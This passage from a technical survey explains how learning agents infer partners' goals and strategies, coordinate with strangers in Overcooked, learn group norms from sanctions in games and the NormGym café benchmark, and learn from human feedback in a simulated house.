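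The designers wrote the inference by hand. For every goal $g$ that another agent might have, the robot predicts a path to $g$ and measures the distance $d_g$ between that path and the one it has seen so far. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(g\mid h)\propto p(g)\,e^{-\beta d_g}$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations, $p(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the robot sees any movement, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against a goal. If two buildings start out equally likely, $\beta=1$, and the distances are 1 for building A and 3 for building B, the probability of A is 88 per cent.

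The robots learn what to do with these beliefs. The value of pursuing goal $k$ is

$$u(k)=\theta_k+\sum_j\sum_l\theta_{k,l}\,p(g_j=l\mid h)$$

The weight $\theta_k$ is the value of the goal itself, and $\theta_{k,l}$ is the change in that value if another agent $j$ is pursuing goal $l$. The weights differ between robots and people. Suppose watching a building is worth 1, and this value falls by 2 if another robot is watching the same building. If the other robot is heading for building A with probability 0.88 and building B with probability 0.12, A is worth $1-2\times0.88=-0.76$ and B is worth $1-2\times0.12=0.76$, so the robot should watch B.

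Reinforcement learning produced such weights, with a penalty for duplicating another robot's choice and a bonus for watching a building that a person was approaching. The table shows the percentage of entries that the robots saw after training in a town with five buildings, and then in a new town with four.

| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| Follow any person in view | 31.4 | 35.2 |
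| Recurrent network without explicit beliefs | 23.6 | 14.3 |
| Explicit beliefs | 59.3 | 77.3 |

The recurrent network sent all three robots to the same building, while the robots with explicit beliefs spread out. Three robots watching three different buildings would see about 60 per cent of entries in the first town and 75 per cent in the new town, which had fewer buildings. This probably explains why the robots did better in the new town. A script that assigned each robot its own building would have done about as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the robots learned to divide the work than that they could read people's intentions.

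The method also relies on the designer's list of goals and on partners that take predictable paths to them. It cannot represent a partner whose goal is missing from the list, and a partner that takes a misleading route will produce a confident but wrong belief about its goal.

### Anticipating how a partner will learn

A partner that is still learning will change its strategy in response to what the agent does. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that builds in an assumption about that change. The paper's main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect and can react to earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, can sustain cooperation in this game, but ordinary learners rarely find it.

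An ordinary, or naive, learner adjusts its weights $\theta^1$ to raise its return $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ as if its partner's weights $\theta^2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent raises $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, the return it expects after its partner has taken one learning step. It assumes that the partner is naive, so $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$. For small steps, this gives the update

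$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two agents' step sizes. The term $\delta\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1$ is ordinary learning. In the rest of the formula, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ shows which changes in the partner would benefit the agent, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ shows how the agent can steer the partner's learning. An agent that always defects gives its partner no reason to cooperate. If it cooperates more often after the partner has cooperated, the partner's next update moves towards cooperation, which raises the agent's own return.

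Foerster and colleagues used the prison sentences described earlier as negative rewards. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 of constant mutual defection, whereas two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played against a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tested neural networks in the Coin Game. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, while about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's weights from its actions instead of having access to them.

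The assumption of a naive partner is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show the harm this can do with a tandem whose riders face opposite directions. The riders push with forces $x$ and $y$, and try to minimize the losses

$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

In the tandem game, two riders pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, and their losses are $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$. The squared term penalizes pushing against each other, and the other term reflects that pedalling forwards is easier. Naive learners can settle where $x+y=1$, and if they push equally, each has a loss of 0. A LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects its partner to give way, but the partner does the same. Setting the LOLA updates to zero gives $x+y=(1-2\alpha)/(1-4\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. At $\alpha=0.1$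 the total force is 1.33, and two riders who push equally each have a loss of 0.44. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Their method reduces the shaping term when it would push the agents away from a stable solution, and it still learns tit-for-tat.

Correcting LOLA's assumption about its partner is not enough. When Foerster and colleagues had one agent correctly model its partner as a LOLA learner, both agents earned slightly less than two ordinary LOLA agents. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) trained pairs of update rules so that each correctly predicted the other's updates. These rules worked with a wider range of step sizes and earned nearly the best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma, though they did not find tit-for-tat. But the paper also proved that even mutually correct assumptions can push agents away from stable solutions. The method also needs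 the partner's weights and payoffs, which an agent working with strangers would not have.

### Inferring a strategy from the history of play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per episode, without giving them a list of goals or a rule for how partners learn. Each player earned 1 point a round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and its partner lost 1.

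The agents had recurrent networks and played half their training episodes against other learning agents and half against partners with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they faced from the moves alone.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with a standard policy-gradient method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), and with predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, a network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, shifts its choices towards moves that lead to more reward, and retrains the network on the resulting games. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another, on average over ten random seeds.

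The researchers used separate experiments to trace how this happened. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during an episode and move towards the best response without further changes to its weights. This adaptation through the network's memory is called in-context learning.

They then froze the adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for a partner while keeping most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. Under the payoffs above, for example, a player can extort its partner by cooperating with the following probabilities:

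| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the partner defected | 0.3 |
| Only the extorter defected | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A partner that always defects against the extorter earns nothing, because both end up defecting permanently. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.43 points a round, while the extorter averages 1.29. A partner that adapts to increase its own reward will therefore cooperate, even though the extorter earns three times as much.

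Weis and colleagues let two agents that had learned extortion train against each other. Two copies of the strategy in the table would get stuck in mutual defection, but each would reward the other for cooperating more. The trained agents drew more cooperation from each other within an episode, and the weight updates then reinforced it. Pairs trained with PPI settled on cooperation, while those trained with A2C moved towards it at first but, with some seeds, later returned to defection.

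Cooperation also collapsed in the full experiment when agents received information identifying their partner, either the probabilities of its fixed strategy or a signal that it was a learner. An agent with this information can learn a separate response to each kind of partner, including plain defection against learners. It no longer needs to adapt during the episode, so a partner has little to gain from trying to influence it.

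Agents that met only other learners also ended up defecting, because they had no varied partners to adapt to. The PPI agents in this comparison also had different initial training data, which came from random moves instead of games between random strategies. The A2C agents had no such initial training, so their defection is stronger evidence that varied partners matter.

### Does the result extend to other games?

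In *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) had already reached cooperation by mixing two kinds of agent. Naive learners updated their weights between batches of games, while the other agents had memory covering many games and could see how their behaviour affected a partner's later strategy. The agents with longer memories extorted the naive learners and cooperated with one another, but ended up defecting when the group had no naive learners. Weis and colleagues removed the need for two kinds of agent, since each of their agents adapts quickly within an episode and learns slowly through its weights.

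Meulemans and colleagues also explain why LOLA's success depends on how many steps ahead it simulates. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts with its partner's current weights. After a few steps, this learner still resembles the partner, so the agent learns to deal with another agent that is trying to influence it. After 20 steps it no longer does, and both agents learn extortion and receive low rewards.

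Weis and colleagues tested their method only on the prisoner's dilemma, while Meulemans and colleagues tested theirs on a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. Their agents earned more together than agents trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. This suggests that mutual influence can support cooperation when cooperating takes a series of actions, at least between two players. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning to discipline one free-rider also hurts everyone else, so the two-player results may not carry over.

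The tendency to extort may carry over more easily. In the 2025 study *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, language-model agents trained to influence a learning partner outperformed that partner in every game tested. In one game, the partner scored less than it would have under mutual defection. An agent that adapts during an interaction but keeps its weights fixed after deployment is in the same position as Weis and colleagues' frozen agent, and a partner that learns over many meetings could exploit it.

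The designer still chooses the partner pool. Weis and colleagues limited the fixed strategies to remembering one round, and set how likely each strategy was and how often agents would meet them. Their tests show that removing these partners destroys cooperation, but do not show how varied the partners need to be or whether a different mix would produce agents that mainly exploit others.

### Intentions in hidden activations

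Agents can learn to represent something about their partners' goals without being explicitly trained to. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. They then fitted a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of a network's activations, to predict the landmark where each partner would finish. The decoder was right 50 to 70 per cent of the time when it used the first hidden layer, compared with 33 per cent by chance. It did worse with the agent's raw observations, so the network had made this information easier to decode.

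"Intention" has a limited meaning here, because the decoder was recovering a forecast based on where everyone stood, not an inference from a partner's behaviour over time. The networks had no memory and received their partners' positions but not their velocities, so they had no information about which way a partner was moving. The decoder also beat chance at the first time step, when there was no earlier behaviour to draw on. As with the "social neurons" described earlier, the test does not show that the agent acted on this information.

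The same study found that jointly trained agents relied heavily on one another's habits. In one training run, an agent took landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the team covered all the landmarks. To test how well agents adapted, Matiisen and colleagues replaced two of the three agents with scripted partners that each always went to its own fixed landmark, so the remaining agent only had to go to the free one. The table shows how often the team covered all three landmarks in that run.

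| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The agents succeeded in 48 per cent of episodes with their training partners. With the scripted partners, they did well when their favourite landmark was free and almost always failed when only their least favourite was free. They had overfitted to their training partners by learning a division of labour that only those partners shared.

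Shuffling the agents' positions in the team before each episode removed this shortcut. Success rates were then similar with trained and scripted partners. The decoder results above come from shuffled agents, because a decoder could score well on the original agents by always naming a partner's favourite landmark. Training several versions of each agent improved results with familiar partners but did not close the gap with scripted ones, so adding partners does not guarantee that they differ in ways that matter.

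### Cooking with strangers

Overfitting is especially harmful when an agent must cooperate with a person it has never met. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why an agent that succeeds against people in competitive games may still cooperate poorly with them. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In one of the paper's cooperative examples, an agent chooses a branch worth 8 points because it expects its partner to play perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

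In a test based on the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks easily block each other, while others require them to divide the work.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others in a population of learning agents. They also recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained networks to imitate them. A third group of agents trained with one of these imitators, and another imitator, built from separate recordings, stood in for a person in the tests.

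The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with a human imitator did considerably better. With real people, the pattern was similar but weaker. Training with the imitator helped in most kitchens, and significantly in some. The population agents' failure fits the findings of Matiisen and colleagues, since partners that learn together can settle on shared habits that other partners do not know.

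Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, creates more varied partners without human data. The designer trains several self-play agents from different random seeds and saves copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then trains with these frozen copies. Different seeds can produce different habits, and the early copies behave like less skilled partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure.

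This variety can still leave out important differences. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with scripted cooks that do only part of the job. When the partner only served soup, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, the agent fetched a dish about 22 times per episode and served nothing. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play also mostly served, and did little if the partner was already serving. The agent trained with *PopGen*'s more varied partners put about five onions per episode in the pot when its partner only served. With the partner that never started the pot, it still served less than one soup per episode.

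Other methods deliberately train partners with different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a user study in one kitchen, where people scored higher on average with an agent trained this way than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant ($p=0.045$).

Most of these agents were trained and tested in the same kitchen. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a self-play agent in many generated kitchens and found that it also coordinated better with new partners. One plausible reason is that a fixed routine is of little use when the layout keeps changing. Jha and colleagues did not get good results when they varied the partners as well as the kitchens.

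Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a population of self-play agents across many generated kitchens, saved copies at different skill levels, and trained a new agent with these copies in the same range of kitchens. They also gave the new agent an auxiliary loss for predicting the next state, as Ndousse and colleagues had done. Without this loss, the agent performed clearly worse with unfamiliar partners.

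A simple foraging game shows what varied partners and varied environments each contribute to training. Two agents earn reward only if they both go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained with self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new locations. Agents trained with self-play across many environments coped with new locations, but less well with new partners. When both the locations and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners and environments.

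In Overcooked, 73 people played with this agent and five other agents in two standard kitchens. They scored significantly higher with it than with any of the others, including Fictitious Co-Play, and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five had trained separately in each.

Scores alone can be a poor measure of teamwork because a skilled agent can do well mostly by itself in some kitchens. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore tests teams of two and three in kitchens where solo routines are not enough. In a study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counted collisions per delivery. Its agent, which had trained with a range of deliberately imperfect partners, got in people's way less often.

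A partner may also want something that the game does not reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play ignored the person's choice of ingredients and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had different habits and levels of skill, but all had learned from the same reward, so none would have insisted on tomatoes. The partners that Zhang and colleagues trained also learned from a single shared reward. To prepare an agent for people with other preferences, a designer would have to think of those preferences, or find a way to generate them, before training.

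## Learning a community's rules from sanctions

A group may care about things that the task does not reward and expect every newcomer to respect them. A new employee at a care home can change the television channel at any time, and may learn only from the residents' reactions that nobody changes it during the news. An artificial agent faces the same problem when an action is possible but forbidden. Chen and colleagues' robots avoided this problem because the designers knew the convention for passing and wrote the penalty themselves. Without a penalty written in advance, the agent has to work out which feature of an act led to the sanction.

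Suppose someone in an orange shirt leaves a café by the bottom door on turn 7, and the others disapprove. The rule might be that nobody may use that door, that nobody may move on odd-numbered turns, or that people in orange must leave by another door. If someone in green then leaves by the bottom door on turn 10 and nobody objects, the door is not closed to everyone. If someone walks across the room on turn 11 and nobody objects, moving on odd-numbered turns is allowed too. The two acts that drew no reaction leave an observing agent with only the rule about orange shirts.

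### One useful taboo and one useless one

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which a rule protects agents from a danger they can hardly discover alone. Eight agents collect berries of 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which colour caused the drop.

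Any agent can fire a punishing beam. The agent that fires loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. Without taboos, an agent never gains by firing. When the poisonous berry is taboo, an agent that eats one changes colour, which the other agents can see but it cannot. Whoever hits this marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The offender's loss is almost the value of nine berries, and it can come long before the poison takes effect. In another version of the game, a harmless berry is also taboo, with the same mark and payoffs.

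The designers fixed the rules, the mark and the incentive to punish. The agents had to learn to hit marked partners, and to work out which berries to avoid from the hits they received.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was a taboo, they first stopped hitting unmarked partners, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. An agent has little reason to avoid a berry until eating it reliably leads to punishment.

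Agents with two taboos broke the rules more often at first and received more punishment than agents with one. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many berries were forbidden, and were better at avoiding the poison. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attributes this to practice. Hitting a marked partner takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so the useless taboo gave agents more chances to learn enforcement. Agents still had to learn to avoid each colour separately, but this was easier in a group that punished reliably.

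Practice at punishing lowers the group's total, by 20 points for each punishment that hits a marked agent and 55 for each that hits an unmarked one. The second taboo raised the total only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, they found a significant advantage in three, two of which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some populations with one taboo went back to punishing unmarked partners, but none with two taboos did.

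The advantage tended to grow with more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though not steadily. Among group sizes from six to ten, it was largest at eight, the researchers' standard setting. The benefit of a useless rule may therefore depend heavily on the details of the game.

### What arbitrary rules reveal about a group

An earlier argument for such rules is that they provide information rather than practice. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if one agent's obedience directly benefits another, and silly if it does not. In their model, members of a group do not know how many of the others punish violations. If too few do, a member is better off leaving. Every interaction reveals whether one bystander is a punisher, but a member can gain or lose only in interactions that involve an important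 rule. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for each interaction that puts it at risk, so it learns whether to stay after fewer risky interactions.

In simulated groups of 100, those with many silly rules were better at surviving an unfounded loss of confidence in enforcement, and they broke up faster when punishers really had become too rare. This held only when punishers lost very little by signalling their readiness to punish. When signalling reduced their payoff by 0.02 per interaction, compared with a stake of 1 in important interactions, groups with many silly rules collapsed.

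Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think silly rules matter to the people who follow them. The Awá people of Brazil keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, and they mock the one man who uses bright ones. An AI system that learned arrow-making by copying only the steps that improve the arrows would break the Awá's rules.

### Predicting what the group will punish

The poison game marked offenders so that agents could see whom to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues instead had each agent learn what its group disapproves of. Their agents can zap any partner within range. Whenever an agent has a partner in range, the training program records what the agent saw just beforehand and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All the agents learn from the full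 record, but they have no access to one another's rewards or policies. The researchers compare the record to a shared database of drivers honking at each other, which could cover human drivers as well as self-driving cars.

From this record, each agent trains a classifier $\Psi$, a network that looks at a view $c$ and estimates how likely the group is to disapprove. Training minimizes

$$L=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\text{zaps}}\log\Psi(c)-\frac{1}{P'}\sum_{\text{no zap}}\log\bigl(1-\Psi(c)\bigr)$$

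with $P=32$ recorded zaps and $P'=1{,}024$ missed opportunities in each batch. Because the loss averages the two groups separately, rare zaps count as much as the far more common decisions not to fire. The classifier therefore learns to output more than 0.5 for any view that is more typical of zaps than of held fire.

For example, suppose half of all opportunities involve grey partners, and agents zap grey partners 5 per cent of the time and coloured ones 2 per cent of the time. An ideal classifier would output 0.59 for grey and 0.36 for coloured. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward for punishing as the group does:

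$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c)\ge0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c)<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap}\end{cases}$$

In the example, agents now get a bonus for zapping grey partners and a penalty for zapping coloured ones. A difference of three percentage points, which may have arisen by chance, can grow into a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Agents learn to comply to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

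They tested the method in two games where agents have to agree on what work to do. In one, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one, but half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which no apples grow if agents clean both equally. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and a grey agent has usually been eating without working.

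Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one kind of work, and they earned more on average than ordinary learners. The number of zaps hardly changed in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how agents used their zaps rather than from zapping less. The norms were not always good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and punished agents that planted anything else.

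The designers also chose to count every zap as disapproval when training the classifier. Agents sometimes zap a partner to reach food first, so the classifier may learn to treat standing near a berry as something the group disapproves of. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first norms may have been about as simple as this.

Agents that learned only from zaps they had observed themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with access to the public record, which provided many more examples. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because when training continued, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier no longer receives examples of it and loses the ability to identify it as something the group punishes.

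Freezing the classifier avoids this problem, but an agent with a frozen classifier cannot learn the rules of a new group. The classifier also receives only one image at a time, so it can recognize an offence only if the offence leaves a visible trace, such as a change in the offender's colour. It could not learn a rule against moving on two consecutive turns unless something in the image showed whether the agent had moved on the previous turn.

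### Joining a community with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar community's rule within 200 steps. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a grid world laid out as a café and has a task such as finding a seat and then leaving. One hidden rule applies to everyone. Agents can break it, but an offender is marked with a red X for one step and loses 20 points, as much as the newcomer earns for completing both parts of its task.

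The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary rules so that language models could not succeed by recalling familiar customs. The rules belong to four families:

- Access (12 rules): where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the bottom door.
- Procedure (11 rules): how or when an agent may act. For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 rules): how agents must line up at a counter, for example in a zigzag.
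- Allocation (11 rules): who may use a shared resource. For example, agents with different shirt colours must use different exits.

At each step, a language model playing the newcomer chose an action and wrote down its current belief about the rule. After 200 steps, the researchers froze this belief and tested the model in three new episodes in the café and three in a layout it had not seen, such as a bank or library. In every test, the shortest route broke the rule. Since an agent could avoid violations by standing still, the main measure is joint success, the percentage of episodes in which the newcomer completed the whole task without a violation. Task success gives half credit for completing one of the task's two parts, regardless of violations.

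| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| Best deep Q-network | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |

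GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7 per cent of coordination episodes in the café, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation rules, with 48.5 per cent to Claude Opus 5's 30.3 per cent.

The human result in the table uses only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a random selection of 25, which gives about four attempts per rule, whereas each model had only one learning period per rule. The human score of 88 per cent corresponds to at least one person succeeding on 22 of the 25 rules. It shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but not how often a typical person would.

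The deep Q-networks, which use a neural network for the Q-learning described earlier, had much more practice, with a separate network trained for a million steps on each rule. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks almost always finished the task in the café but rarely followed the rule. With penalties, task success fell to 16 per cent or less, while joint success rose by only a few points. These networks waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in a fifth of the café tests they waited on every step. They had apparently learned that moving was risky, but not which moves the rule allowed.

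Real communities are less orderly than the one in NormGym. Scripted planners control every agent except the newcomer. During the learning period, one of these agents ignores the rule, while the rest know it and account for it in their plans. The environment issues every sanction immediately and without error, so no one has to decide whether to punish, and no one overlooks or excuses an offence. The newcomer cannot sanction anyone either. NormGym therefore does not test enforcement, although Li and colleagues include sanctioning others in their description of normative competence.

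### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved rapidly during the first 50 steps and then changed little, even though the models kept breaking the rule and being sanctioned. Beliefs improved most after a model broke the rule itself, less after it saw others break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Human participants more often reported learning by watching others, or from both kinds of evidence.

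In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Any one of these moves could have disproved the rule, but the model dropped it only after it was sanctioned itself.

The design of the test may have contributed to this pattern. According to the paper's appendix, the models' memory contained the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps that had involved a sanction. Moves that drew no sanction therefore soon dropped out of memory, unless the model had used them to revise its written belief. The prompt also described sanctions on the newcomer in words, while sanctions on other agents appeared as marks in the image. A model with a complete written record of everyone's moves and sanctions might learn more from others.

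### Rules that nobody enforced

Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol divide each model's final beliefs into separate rules and compare them with the true rule. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent were spurious, meaning that the true rule neither contained nor implied them. Another 29 per cent repeated the instructions, such as the one to avoid collisions. Only a small fraction were at least partly correct, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated fewer rules.

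Claude Opus 5 nevertheless had the highest joint success. Each community has only one rule, so a model that identifies it and adds several guesses will have a low percentage of correct rules. In one case, Claude Opus 5 worked out that agents had to queue in a line that bent to the left, but also believed that they had to leave by a particular route and stay out of certain areas. Extra rules like these may add only a few steps to an agent's path. Joint success counts them as errors only if they stop the agent from finishing its task, so it can overstate how well a model understands the community. A care robot with similar beliefs might avoid a room where someone needs help.

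Another test checked whether models mistake a common habit for a rule. The researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six rules but did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses to mean that agents were queueing and giving way to one another. The test included only rules the model had already mastered, so the habits might have caused more confusion with harder ones.

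### Training models to infer rules

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, using a separate copy of the model for each family. They trained some copies to pick the true rule from a list given a record of an episode, some to choose a permitted action, some to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule, and some to both choose actions and judge moves.

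The models improved considerably at these exercises. On unfamiliar rules, for example, their accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent. But the improvement hardly carried over to the full test, where the original model had a joint success of zero. Joint success was still zero after training on judging moves alone, 2.0 per cent after training on choosing actions alone, and 3.9 per cent after training on picking rules alone. It reached 13.7 per cent (7 of 51 episodes) after training on both actions and judgements.

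The comparison does not isolate the value of each exercise, because all the models except those trained only on judgement had first learned from successful episodes by other language models. Even the best-trained models hardly revised their beliefs after watching other agents. They had become better at judging a move when prompted, but did not use that ability to work out the rule while pursuing their own task.

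## Learning from people's judgements when to help and when to hold back

Much unwelcome behaviour breaks no rule. Nobody punishes a guest who fills in the last clue of someone else's crossword, but the person solving it could say that the help was unwelcome. A designer can collect such judgements, train a model to predict them, and reward an agent according to the predictions. The influence and empowerment rewards described earlier don't require these judgements, but they give an agent no way to learn that its help was annoying.

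### Turning judgements into a reward

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this approach at DeepMind to train an agent in a simulated house. A person spends five minutes asking the agent questions and giving it tasks, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. The agent had first learned by imitating people who played the agent's role.

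Raters then watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint and clicked whenever it got closer to doing what the person wanted or further from it. They marked picking up the right object as positive and dropping it as negative. They made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

Many systems learn from people who compare two responses to the same request. Comparing whole episodes is harder, because two five-minute episodes may involve different rooms, tasks and conversations. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared moments within one episode. They took a rater's positive mark between two moments as a sign that the rater preferred the later one.

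A network called the reward model learns to predict these preferences. It assigns a utility $U(x_{\le t})$ to each moment, where $x_{\le t}$ contains all the images and dialogue up to step $t$. For a later step $t'$, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the later moment is

$$P(t'\text{ preferred to }t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[U(x_{\le t'})-U(x_{\le t})]}}$$

If the utility rises from 1 to 3, for example, the probability is 88 per cent. Training raises the probability when the marks between the two moments are positive and lowers it when they are negative. The researchers ignored pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

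The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t=U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly dropping a cup and picking it up again, as long as the reward model gives the final situation the same utility as it would have after a single pick-up.

The reward model could still learn that picking things up is good whatever the person asked for. To create examples of incorrect behaviour, the researchers replaced either the person's instruction or the agent's reply in about a third of the training episodes with one from another episode, so the two usually no longer matched.

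Training with live people would have taken too long, so Abramson and colleagues placed the agent in copies of recorded episodes. The person's side of the recording played back step by step while the agent acted freely. The agent had little chance to learn when to ask for clarification, because the recorded person could not answer.

In a final test with live people, the agent succeeded in 89 per cent of interactions, significantly more often than the agent trained only by imitation. The paper gives this as 92 per cent of the human success rate in some places and 93 per cent in others. The researchers also trained an agent with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly in 162 difficult situations taken from people's interactions with agents. The human judgements covered requests for which the programmers had written no rewards.

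A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the raters saw, so it can become less reliable as training changes the agent's behaviour. Abramson and colleagues tested a solution on requests to build towers. They collected 55,000 episodes from the imitation agent, marked them, trained a new agent, and then repeated the process with 66,000 episodes from the new agent. Performance improved each time, and the agent from the second round outscored people on this task.

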